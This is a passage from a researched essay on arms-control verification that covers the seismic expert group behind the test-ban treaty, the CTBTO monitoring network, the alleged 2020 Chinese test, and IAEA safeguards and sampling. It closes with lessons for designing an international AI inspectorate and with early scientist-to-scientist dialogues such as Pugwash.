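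During years of preparation, two smaller exchanges and a test among five countries had shown that the weather network could carry seismic data. The meteorological organisation authorised its regular use for seismic bulletins from December 1983. But reading the signals by hand was a heavy burden on the stations, and the group had no significant experience of transmissions from Africa, South America or Antarctica.

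GSETT-2 tested both levels of data. The group agreed to the test in 1987, rehearsed it on a smaller scale, and ran the main phase from 22 April to 9 June 1991, with Basham as coordinator. The experts gave their preliminary results in a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). Over 42 consecutive days, 34 countries contributed records from 60 stations. Twelve were arrays, groups of seismometers that operate together and are better at picking up weak signals. More than 100 people worked at the national centres, which sent their results to four experimental international centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. The satellite link between Moscow and Washington began operating a week after the trial started.

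The communications worked well, and fewer than 2 percent of the 36,000 messages contained format errors. Sharing waveforms was more widespread than one might have expected from the arguments of 1977: 27 countries supplied more than 80,000 segments, and the waveforms considerably improved the lists of events, especially the estimates of depth. Many of the other results were poor:

- About 20 percent of the 65,000 signal detections arrived after the deadline.
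- Analysts could not match more than half of the detections to any event.
- Most final bulletins, due after seven days, came a day or two late, and a few came more than two weeks late.
- The locations given for larger earthquakes were scattered well away from the known boundaries between tectonic plates, where most such earthquakes occur.

The four centres also disagreed with one another. Each had access to essentially the same data, yet only about 40 percent of the events in the final bulletins appeared in the reports of all four centres, and about 60 percent in those of at least three. Under the compromise of 1977, having several centres was supposed to make the system more reliable, but it also produced different lists of events. Analysts had to reconcile these lists every day, and a government under suspicion could have cited whichever one suited it.

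Another weakness was the network's uneven coverage. The group relied on stations that countries already operated or planned, and most of the good ones were in the northern hemisphere. The experts pointed this out in 1978 and found the situation essentially unchanged in 1984. In 1991 about half of the stations were still in and around Europe, where they detected many quarry blasts and other tiny events, while coverage of Africa and South America remained sparse. The detection threshold therefore varied greatly from one region to another.

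GSETT-2 was a serious test of collecting and exchanging data, but it did not test whether the system could detect a secret nuclear test. The group's official title included the words "detect and identify seismic events", but after 15 years it had still not examined how well its data could distinguish explosions from earthquakes. The experts acknowledged this in 1991. They called the subject crucial for states that wanted to monitor a ban, and said that the new data gave them a common basis for starting work on it.

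The third trial, GSETT-3, replaced the competing centres with a single prototype centre in Arlington, Virginia, which ran continuously from January 1995 to February 2000. The August 1994 plan had 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations, plus data from national centres. Computers in Arlington detected signals and matched them to events, and analysts checked the results and issued a bulletin every day. More than 50 countries operated stations, supplied data or sent staff. The bulletins eventually listed 99,212 events, or more than 50 a day, and earthquake agencies used them to improve their products. The centre later took in hydroacoustic, infrasound and radionuclide data as well, from more than 200 facilities in total.

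The results of GSETT-2 were evidence that one centre was better than four. But the Soviet Union, which had insisted on several centres, broke up six months after the trial, so it is hard to know whether the evidence or the change of government removed the obstacle to a single centre.

### What passed into the treaty

Negotiations on a comprehensive ban began at the Conference on Disarmament in January 1994. The experts reported directly to the negotiators. Their *Report of the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts* (Conference on Disarmament, 1994), sent that March, covered seismic monitoring and the upcoming third trial, GSETT-3. The trial ran alongside the negotiations and had been going for about 20 months when the treaty opened for signature in September 1996.

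The treaty's seismic network closely resembles the one in the group's plan. It has 50 primary stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations, which send data on request. National data centres and a single international centre are also in the treaty, as is the principle that states make the final judgement about an event. The hydroacoustic, infrasound and radionuclide networks follow the same general pattern of stations on national territory that feed a common centre. (The treaty's inspections had a separate history, although members discussed them at a workshop in Sicily in 1993.)

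The group passed on software and trained people, as well as a design, to the new organisation in Vienna. The organisation received the Arlington centre's programs in a series of releases, completed in early 2002. Many former GSE members joined its staff or represented their governments in its working group on verification. Few expert groups have had so much of their work put into operation, and this part of the claim for the GSE's influence is well supported.

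### Did the group make the treaty possible?

The larger claim is that without the group there would have been no treaty, or at least not in 1996. *Process Toward a World Free of Nuclear Weapons*, an article that urges scientists to help with disarmament, describes the test ban as more dependent on science and technology for verification than any other international treaty. If states would not sign a ban they could not monitor, and the GSE gave them a tested way to monitor it, then the group removed an obstacle to the treaty.

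Much of the evidence for this comes from people who were there. Console was a member from the first session to the last, and two other veterans of the group and the treaty's history reviewed his text. He relies in places on an inside history that Dahlman and three colleagues published in 2020. Dahlman chaired the group until 1996 and then, according to the Asan Institute's biography of him, headed the Vienna working group on verification for another ten years. Participants know things that nobody else does, and there is no reason to doubt their account of who met when and what they tested, but they are less reliable on what would have happened without them.

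Basham's confidential reports are a useful check because he was writing for colleagues in Ottawa who had to decide how much money to spend. In 1977 he did not describe the group as changing governments' minds. He wrote that the American government would rely mainly on its own monitoring systems and still thought verification inadequate without some form of on-site inspection. Japan had proposed an international committee that might examine suspicious events, but the idea apparently came from its foreign ministry, which had not consulted the Japanese seismologist in the group. These are only early impressions, and Basham went on to give the GSE much more of his time.

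The rival explanation is the end of the Cold War, and the timing supports it. By the end of the 1960s, according to Richards and Zavales, seismologists could already monitor to the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. The three-power talks that began in 1977 ended in 1980 without a treaty, although the GSE had by then submitted two reports. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990 and the United States its last in September 1992, both before GSETT-3 began. Governments seem to have decided to stop testing for reasons that had little to do with how well GSETT-3's data centre in Virginia performed.

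The thaw also helps to explain the group's progress. In 1977 the Soviet Union did not want a full trial before a treaty, but by 1991 it was operating one of the four international centres and exchanging data with Washington by satellite. The same political change may have led to both better trials and a greater willingness to sign a ban. If so, the order in which they came is little evidence that one caused the other.

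Even so, the Cold War explanation does not account for the kind of treaty governments signed or how quickly they agreed on its monitoring system. In 1963 they had avoided the verification problem by leaving underground tests out of the test ban. In 1994 they could start from a design that dozens of countries had helped to write, whose faults were known and whose prototype was about to go into operation. Without the group, negotiators could have commissioned similar work, but the GSE's experience suggests it would have taken much longer than the two and a half years they needed for the whole treaty. The GSE had taken several years just to agree on a data format and get permission to use the weather network. Most plausibly, politics produced the decision to ban tests, while the group made a verified ban quicker to negotiate and largely determined how the seismic monitoring would work.

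That is a smaller achievement than making the treaty possible, but other fields could imitate it more easily because it does not depend on scientists persuading hostile governments to cooperate. Brazil and Norway have drawn on the GSE in proposing a United Nations group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament. In *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, a report by the Vienna research centre VCDNP on a discussion of the plan, their representatives caution that work on verification is neither a substitute for disarmament nor a prerequisite for it.

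## The test-ban monitoring organisation: shared data, national judgement

The organisation that inherited the GSE's design has now lasted longer than the GSE did. States that had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty created it in November 1996 as a Preparatory Commission, to have the monitoring ready when the treaty took effect. Because the treaty still has not taken effect, the commission, usually called the test-ban organisation or CTBTO, runs the monitoring provisionally from Vienna. It has nearly 300 staff from more than 90 countries and an annual budget of about $130 million (CTBTO, 2026).

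Its instruments form the International Monitoring System (IMS), which will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when it is complete.

### From a station to a national data centre

North Korea carried out the last confirmed nuclear test on 3 September 2017. More than 100 facilities detected it within hours, according to the CTBTO's *The longest nuclear test-free period since 1945* (2026).

Suppose waves from such an explosion reach a primary seismic station. The host state owns and operates the station, often through a national institute whose staff maintain the seismometer, power supply and communications. The station transmits its record continuously, in a form that lets recipients check that nobody has altered it. The record travels to Vienna over a closed network of satellite and land links that covers more than 100 countries and territories, as CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional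 Technical Secretariat* (2025) explains.

At the International Data Centre in Vienna, software looks for signals that stand out from the background noise and tries to match signals from different stations to a single event. Waves reach the nearer stations first, so the software can use the arrival times to work out where and when the event happened. The centre also requests segments of data from auxiliary stations. Analysts then check and correct the results and issue a reviewed bulletin.

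Governments can access the raw records as soon as the organisation in Vienna can, so they can start their own analysis before the bulletin appears. Within hours of a suspected explosion, all signatories receive its location, time, depth and magnitude. Analysts at a national data centre can repeat the calculations with software the organisation supplies, and add records from their own country's stations. In 2025 about 2,000 authorised users in 153 states had access to the data, while the other 34 signatories did not yet.

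Seismic stations make up just over half of the network. Hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, where it travels so far that a handful of stations can cover most of the world's ocean area. Infrasound stations record sound too low for people to hear, including sound that can reveal an explosion in the atmosphere.

None of these three methods can prove that an explosion was nuclear. For that, the organisation relies on radionuclide stations, which collect radioactive particles and, at some sites, radioactive gases. The gases are especially useful after an underground test, because they can seep out through rock that traps the particles. Analysts use weather models to estimate where the gases came from. But the gases may take days to reach a station, or never reach one, and analysts have to distinguish them from radioactivity produced by natural sources or other human activity. By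 mid-2025 the organisation had installed 32 of the 40 planned gas-detection systems and certified 26 of them.

### How well the network works

The organisation had installed 301 of its 321 stations by 30 June 2025 and certified 292. In February 2026 it reported 307 certified facilities out of 337, a total that includes the laboratories (CTBTO, 2026). *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* (Seismological Society of America, 2025) gives a count of 307 out of 321, which seems to mix up facilities and stations. Each day the network sends Vienna 36 gigabytes of data, about 70 times as much as national centres sent during the whole of the GSE's 1991 trial.

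Even certified stations have gaps in their data. In 2024 average data availability was about 88 percent for the primary seismic stations, 84 percent for the auxiliary ones, which host states are responsible for maintaining, and almost 98 percent for the infrasound stations. As the network nears completion, the organisation is shifting its focus from building stations to replacing old equipment.

The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. For the first, in October 2006, the data centre used 22 detections to narrow the location to an area of 880 square kilometres. For the sixth, in 2017, it used 189 detections to narrow it to 109 square kilometres, which would be much easier for inspectors to search. The network had more certified stations by then, but the explosion was also far stronger. Its magnitude was 6.07, compared with 4.08 in 2006, so its seismic waves were roughly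 100 times larger. These figures alone therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from the network.

This is a good record, but North Korea announced every one of the tests, so it is weaker evidence about a small explosion that a government is trying to hide. Robert Floyd, the organisation's executive secretary, says that the IMS can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. He gives no probability with the figure, so it is not a detection threshold in the full sense. In *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, an interview for the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, Floyd told Chernenko that the negotiators had aimed for 1,000 tonnes. He expects the network to become more sensitive but never to detect explosions with yields close to zero.

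However, the treaty bans nuclear explosions of every size, so the network may miss some forbidden explosions. The organisation has not always been careful about this in public. On 30 October 2025, CTBTO (2025) claimed that the IMS "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet".

### Who decides what an event was

The treaty's protocol makes each state responsible for the final judgement about any event. The organisation's technical staff collect, analyse and pass on the data, but do not declare that a nuclear test has taken place. If a government asks the data centre to help identify the source of an event, the analysis is available to everyone but counts as that government's own work.

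The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) gives all member states equal access to the data. They can also use evidence from their own satellites and other national means. An Executive Council of member states would consider complaints about cheating. It could ask a state to put matters right and refer the case to the full membership. The council cannot exercise these powers until the treaty is in force.

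This arrangement protects governments from an unwelcome verdict by international officials, and it is hard to imagine the nuclear powers accepting anything else. It also protects the staff, who come from rival states. The treaty forbids them to take instructions from any government, and that rule is easier to follow if they don't have to judge whether their own country has broken the treaty.

Smaller countries probably gain the most, because the IMS lets their analysts look at the same records as the great powers' analysts. Without it, a government with no large seismic network of its own would have to trust what the great powers told it. But equal access is of little use to a country without trained analysts, which is one reason the organisation has trained more than 12,700 station operators and national data centre staff since 1999.

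The main drawback of national judgement is that nobody gives an authoritative answer on whether an event was a nuclear test. A government can accuse another on weak evidence or ignore strong evidence against an ally, and the data centre will not contradict it. Publishing the measurements makes some claims harder to defend, but a weak signal can be consistent with several claims.

### The experts who remain involved

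The closest successor to the GSE is Working Group B, in which experts from the signatory states advise the Preparatory Commission on verification. Its members represent governments, as the GSE's did, but it can also call on a permanent technical staff. For example, it asked the staff in Vienna to analyse what it would take to keep the auxiliary stations running, and received a preliminary cost estimate. The treaty would also let the organisation's head appoint temporary groups of scientific experts for particular questions.

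National experts still help to test the system. The United States has donated software that it developed for its own data centre, and the organisation is adapting it for Vienna. Experts from 25 national data centres have been testing the tool that analysts will use to review events. In 2026 about 250 people from more than 60 countries, including Russia, took part in a practice inspection in Namibia. According to Floyd, a separate group first planted evidence for the inspectors to find, then one team played the inspectors and others played the inspected state. The exercise was much like the GSE's technical trials, but it tested on-site inspection, which the GSE had not designed.

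Outside researchers meet the organisation's staff at the science and technology conferences, which began in 2011 and take place every two years. The eighth, in Vienna in September 2025, had 2,088 attendees. Subjects ranged from computer models of explosions to the use of seafloor cables as seismic sensors. Such research can help with real cases. After the network detected two small events in northern Iran in October 2024, methods for telling explosions from earthquakes helped confirm that both were natural. The conferences are open to many more people than Working Group B, but they don't give governments agreed advice.

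### Nine missing ratifications

The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. These are the states that took part in the final negotiations in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors. The rule was meant to include every country likely to matter, but it also gave each of them a veto. According to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), the negotiations in Geneva ended without consensus in August 1996, and the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by a vote on 10 September.

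By the summer of 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it. Tonga was the latest, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Nine of the required 44 ratifications are still missing:

- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified.
- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.
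- Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023.

Better monitoring has not been enough to change this. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, when the network had far fewer stations, and has not voted on it again. Russia said it revoked its ratification to match the American position, so the decision was not a complaint about the monitoring. Shortly afterwards, in December 2023, it finished the last of the 32 IMS facilities on its territory, and it still sends their data to Vienna. This is remarkable technical cooperation, given that the Soviet delegation of 1977 was reluctant to share even sample seismograms, but it took place while Russia's legal commitment was weakening.

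Entry into force arguably matters little, because states have mostly stopped testing anyway. They conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature and have tested on only ten occasions since. By 14 January 2026 the world had gone more than eight years without a declared or detected test, the longest such period since 1945. The IMS's contribution to this is doubtful, since the Soviet Union and the United States had stopped testing before it existed, but the threat of exposure may have made it easier for them and others to keep to their decisions.

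That restraint now looks less secure. In October 2025 President Trump said the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, later said this would not involve underground nuclear tests, according to Mail.ru's *В ООН предрекли опасную «спираль» при возобновлении ядерных испытаний*. A Russian deputy foreign minister replied that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did first, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026).

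### The dispute over 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. He said China had concealed its testing by decoupling, which means muffling an explosion in a large cavity. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. China denied it and accused the United States of inventing an excuse to resume its own testing.

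In its first response, CTBTO (2026) said the IMS had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. China's ambassador in Vienna cited the statement when rejecting the accusation, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, gave more details. He said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, China's main test site, about 450 miles away. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything other than an explosion, as quoted in WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. The station, PS23, belongs to the IMS, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The American government was therefore basing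 its public case on data from the international network.

The same day, Floyd confirmed that the IMS had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. The coordinates he gave were about 60 kilometres apart. Both events were far below the 500-tonne level, and he said that the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence. His two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because a signal can be too weak to show whether it came from a nuclear test. But the first could easily be read as meaning that the stations had recorded nothing.

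NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, examined the event independently. It found strong compressional waves, in which rock moves back and forth along the wave's path, and weaker shear waves, in which it moves from side to side. Explosions can produce this pattern, but an earthquake can also appear to, especially when only one station has good records. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

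Yeaw's confidence goes well beyond this evidence. American officials may have secret intelligence to support it, and the treaty allows governments to rely on such sources, but other countries cannot check them. But the weak signal does not rule out a Chinese test. Liang cites an American scientific review that found that decoupling in rock could reduce a test's apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A test of 400 tonnes would then look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes, far below what the IMS can reliably identify.

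The shared data at least narrowed the argument. In 1959 American and Soviet scientists could not agree on how to measure explosions whose size and location they knew. In 2026 officials and outside seismologists could discuss the same faint signal, and disagreed mainly about what had caused it. An inspection soon after the event might have shown the cause, but it was impossible because the treaty was not in force. Both the accuser and the accused were among the states preventing it from taking effect.

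Inspections under the treaty will have to wait, but states could agree to more modest measures. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), director Daryl Kimball urges the nuclear powers to negotiate voluntary measures at their former test sites to show that they are not carrying out small explosions. Non-governmental experts had proposed this in 2005, when some governments dismissed it as premature. No one would have to ratify the treaty first, though the governments whose test sites are under suspicion would still have to consent.

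## The International Atomic Energy Agency: inspectors, laboratories and advisers

The test-ban organisation leaves governments to judge whether a suspicious event was a nuclear test, but staff at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), also in Vienna, draw conclusions themselves. Each year they assess, country by country, whether nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. The agency, founded in 1957, also promotes nuclear power and sets safety standards, but the relevant part of its work here is *safeguards*, the checks that a state is not using civil nuclear technology to make weapons.

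The staff can report a violation but cannot punish it. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, explain that findings go to a 35-state Board of Governors. Thirteen seats are reserved for countries with advanced nuclear technology. The board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

### Declarations, accounts and inspections

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material and where it keeps it. Plant operators measure the material, the national authority reports the figures to the IAEA in Vienna, and inspectors visit to check them. Between visits, the agency relies on cameras, seals and radiation sensors, many of which send their data directly to its offices.

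The accounting resembles a shop's stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

For fuel rods, which inspectors can count, the gap in the accounts should be zero. Plants that process powders or liquids almost never get zero, because every measurement contains some error. Suppose the combined errors at a hypothetical plutonium plant have a standard deviation of 5 kilograms a year. If inspectors will accept only one false alarm in 20 years without theft, they have to ignore any gap smaller than about 8.2 kilograms. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and a theft of that size at this plant would raise the alarm slightly less than half the time. The accounts therefore have a detection threshold, as a seismic network does, and cameras and seals help to make up for it.

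Since the 1990s the agency has also evaluated each state as a whole. A group of staff led by a country officer compares the state's declarations with inspection results, satellite images, trade data and published information. The group lists the ways the state could obtain material for a weapon, such as diverting declared fuel or building a secret enrichment plant, and estimates how long each would take. Routes that would take two years or less, or that involve the most sensitive material, get the most attention. Several levels of management then review the group's plan for inspecting the state. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how outside experts helped make the time estimates consistent. Specialists from 13 countries, including Russia and the United States, and from the European Commission defined a model secret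 facility with standard processing times.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked the material Iraq had declared and found no sign that any was missing. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover.

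The accounting had largely worked as intended, but it covered only what Iraq had declared. The standard agreement allowed special inspections elsewhere, but in practice the agency needed a reason to request one, and it had little information of its own about undeclared sites.

A reform called Programme 93+2 led to the model Additional Protocol, which the board approved in 1997. States that accept the protocol must also declare activities such as uranium mining, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and relevant research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, often at a day's notice, and take environmental samples there.

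The protocol also allows the agency to reach the *broader conclusion* that all of a country's nuclear material has remained in peaceful use, which means that its staff have found no sign of a hidden programme. Without the protocol, they normally conclude this only about declared material. Reaching the broader conclusion can take years. According to a statement by the EU (2026), the agency has done so for 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others that have accepted both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol.

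States do not have to accept the protocol, and in mid-2025 it was not in force in 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements. It was not in force in Iran in 2002, when an exiled opposition group, rather than the inspectors, exposed the country's secret nuclear work. Inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations.

The IAEA's existing rights are of little use if a government will not honour them. In March 2026 the director general told the agency's board that Iran was still admitting inspectors to facilities unaffected by the attacks of June 2025, but was otherwise withholding reports and access that its safeguards agreement required (IAEA, 2026).

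### Inspectors, advisers and national programmes

The inspectors are international civil servants whom the agency recruits and trains, although a state can refuse particular inspectors. New inspectors take a six-month course of ten modules, which 11 people completed in the year to June 2025. Member states open their nuclear plants for some of the training so that new inspectors can practise in real facilities.

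The director general gets outside advice from the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, set up in 1975. According to the IAEA's *SAGSI on Nucleus*, the director general selects up to 20 members with the consent of their governments, and the group holds two plenary meetings a year. Members serve in a personal capacity, unlike those of the GSE. Floyd (2014), in *The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation*, credits the group with an important part in Programme 93+2 and in writing the criteria for how often and how intensively to inspect. Floyd, who now heads the test-ban organisation, chaired the group at the time, so he knew its work well but was hardly neutral about it. The group advises one official, whereas the GSE sent its reports to a conference of states, and outsiders have a harder time tracing what the group's advice changed.

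The agency gets much of its technology through *support programmes*, in which governments contribute money, equipment and experts for particular tasks. Britain's programme delivered more than £5 million of work on over 35 tasks between 2021 and 2024, according to UKNNL (2026), the national nuclear laboratory that runs it. In the year to June 2025, the American programme delivered a system that automatically checks uranium cylinders, while Sweden and Finland helped to test a robot that inspects spent fuel under water. More than 60 of the support programmes' current tasks concern training.

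This help probably gives wealthy states some influence over which methods develop fastest. But the agency decides what inspectors use in the field, because it tests and authorises the equipment first. The arrangement also gives the agency, which is fairly small, access to specialists it could not afford to employ permanently.

### Sending dust to rival laboratories

Environmental sampling is where the agency relies most on national experts and where it has taken the most care to limit their influence. An inspector wipes a cotton cloth, ten centimetres square, across a surface to pick up dust. Wagman explains in *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin* that inspectors first swipe their own clothes, to account for any particles they have brought with them, and then work in pairs, with one handling the used cloths and the other the clean equipment. The laboratories can detect less than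 a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material.

The cloths go to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria, where staff replace the labels with codes that conceal the country and site. After an initial screening, agency analysts assign each sample to at least two laboratories for detailed work. *Particle analysis* examines individual specks and can show how enriched the uranium is and what process produced it. *Bulk analysis* dissolves the whole cloth and measures the total amounts and average composition. It is more sensitive, but takes three to four weeks on average. Separate laboratories often do the two analyses in parallel, as the IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear* notes, so the second laboratory does not always repeat the first one's measurement.

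In mid-2025 the network had 26 qualified laboratories, run by the European Commission and 13 countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Wagman reports that 16 outside laboratories analysed about 80 percent of the more than 470 environmental samples collected in 2021. One of Britain's two accredited laboratories is at Aldermaston, where the country develops its nuclear warheads, so weapons scientists may handle evidence about other countries' nuclear programmes.

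If one of these laboratories wanted to protect an ally by hiding traces of highly enriched uranium, it would not know which samples came from the ally, so it would have to hide such traces wherever it found them. The agency also mixes in blind quality-control samples, whose contents it already knows. If one in ten of the samples with highly enriched uranium were a control, a laboratory that falsified 20 of those results would have a 12 percent chance of avoiding every control. It would also risk contradicting the second laboratory. Inventing evidence against a rival would be difficult for the same reasons.

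The protection is good but incomplete. A laboratory that knew an ally's programme well might recognise the programme's material from its composition. The choice of a second laboratory is also limited because few can do the work, as the agency acknowledged in a letter quoted by Microscopy Australia. The staff in Vienna who interpret the results know where each sample came from. Other governments receive all the raw data from the test-ban network but not from the agency, so they have to trust those staff more.

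### State evaluation as a model for AI

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines the agency's tools one by one rather than taking up the familiar question of whether AI needs its own IAEA. The paper, presented at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), covers 24 tools used in state evaluation. Krawec sorts them by the source of their information: the state itself, the agency's own inspections and measurements, or other sources, such as news reports and other governments. She looks for an equivalent of each tool for model development and for computing power, and considers how hard it would be to build, whether it needs international cooperation, who would want it and how soon it could start.

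She discusses three tools in detail. She considers the most feasible to be an AI version of the agency's database of open-source information. Twice a day, the agency's database automatically collects news, scientific papers, social media posts and other public material. Analysts then check the entries for their assigned countries, which takes each analyst between five minutes and an hour a day. Independent researchers could build a public database about AI models, chip shipments and company announcements without anyone's permission.

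Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. Some states tell the agency more than their agreements require, for example about trade in uranium ore. AI companies already publish *system cards*, which describe a model's abilities, risks and test results, and could add incident reports or the full results of attempts to make a model misbehave. They might do so to avoid stricter laws, but they could also stop reporting voluntarily.

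Hardware inventories receive the lowest of the three ratings. Developers or data-centre operators would confidentially list their chips and other equipment, which would be the closest equivalent to nuclear accounting. The rating is low because this would require a central authority with the power to demand the lists, and no such authority exists.

These ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, not how much it would detect. A public database would be cheap, but a careful government or company could keep a secret training run out of the news. Still, public information can be worth collecting, since outsiders exposed Iran's programme when inspectors had missed it. A hardware inventory would provide stronger evidence about the data centres it covered, but on its own it would have the weakness that Iraq exploited, because a cheat could leave a data centre off the list.

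Krawec proposes comparing overlapping sources, so that a false declaration would have to pass several independent checks. This is probably the agency's most useful idea for AI, although someone with the skill and access must still follow up discrepancies. She also recommends an international research initiative on verification, perhaps within the OECD's Global Partnership on AI, to encourage American and Chinese collaboration. It could start developing common measurements and reporting rules before governments agreed to create an inspectorate.

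### Finding and keeping AI inspectors

An AI inspectorate would have to compete with AI companies for staff. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts inspectors' pay at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior machine-learning engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, roughly 4 to 38 times as much.

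The article gives no source for either range, and it compares inspectors with some of the best-paid people in the industry. Many inspectors would not need the skills to build a frontier model, and international salaries are usually exempt from national income tax. Even so, an ordinary pay rise would not close the gap, because an international organisation would probably have to pay inspectors more than its own director to match even the bottom of the industry range.

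Keeping them would be difficult too. The OPCW limits staff to seven years' service, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that this already drives away expertise. Such limits open posts to people from more countries and bring in fresh knowledge, which might be especially valuable in AI. But they also force experienced inspectors to look for other jobs, which in AI might be at the companies they inspected.

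The article also estimates that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. A seven-year appointment would span 3.5 to 14 of these cycles, and a six-month cycle would be over by the time a new recruit had finished a course as long as the IAEA's. An AI inspectorate would also need to update its procedures faster than the IAEA does. The IAEA's project to make its analysis of routes to a bomb more consistent ran from 2019 to 2023. That is tolerable because nuclear technology changes slowly, but an AI inspectorate working at the same pace would have rules for models that were no longer used.

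Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation with industry participation modelled on the OPCW's. It would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger some inspections automatically, because the researchers find that states do not formally demand inspections of a violator that has a powerful protector. This system would reduce the need for routine visits, but it would still need experts to set the triggers and recognise false alarms. Those experts would have to know roughly as much about training AI models as the people under inspection.

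An AI inspectorate could also obtain that knowledge the way the IAEA does, through outside laboratories. IAEA inspectors do not have to be experts in mass spectrometry, because national laboratories employ people who are. An AI inspectorate could keep a modest permanent staff and send technical work to national AI safety institutes, some of which already test models together. The institutes would still have to compete with industry for staff. Hiding a model's origin would also be harder than relabelling a piece of cloth, since testers might recognise a well-known model from its answers. But the inspectorate could still have institutes in rival countries test the same model independently, and could slip in models with known faults to check the testers' work.

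## Scientists of rival states working together: from Pugwash to the US–China AI dialogues

Scientists from rival states can meet without the kind of treaty that an international inspectorate needs. *Unofficial dialogue* means talks between experts who do not speak for their governments. Diplomats call it track 2, or track 1.5 if officials attend in a private capacity.

The best-known example is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, named after the Canadian village where 22 scholars from ten countries, nearly all of them scientists, first met in July 1957. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had called for such a meeting in a 1955 manifesto, and Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist born in the village, paid for it. No government authorised the conference, and participants spoke only for themselves, though the three Soviet scientists were less independent than the Americans because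 they could not have left their country without official permission.

Pugwash participants passed ideas between governments but took no measurements themselves. At the London conference of September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations that could record explosions without foreign staff living on site. That December, Khrushchev offered to accept three of these stations and two or three inspections, but Kennedy wanted more inspections. Negotiators dropped the plan for the stations when they gave up on banning underground tests.

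At the 1964 Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overcome them. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected this argument when President Johnson's team put it to him in 1967, and the two countries did not sign a treaty limiting such defences until 1972. American officials were making the same case as the Pugwash scientists, so it is hard to say how much the conferences contributed to the treaty.

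### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In the 1980s scientists took instruments to the other side's territory. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, and the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Soviet government stopped testing in August 1985 and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined in (van der Vink and Paine, *The Politics of Verification*, 1993). Reagan declined, arguing in part that nobody could reliably verify a ban.

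On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and three near the American one in Nevada. A leading Soviet scientist told reporters that the aim was to convince sceptics that monitoring devices in the Soviet Union could verify a test ban (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The Soviet authorities approved the stations even though the defence ministry and the ministry that made nuclear weapons opposed monitoring agreements with the United States. The American government was not a party to the agreement. The NRDC had never done seismological research, so it recruited specialists from American universities, and private foundations paid most of the American costs.

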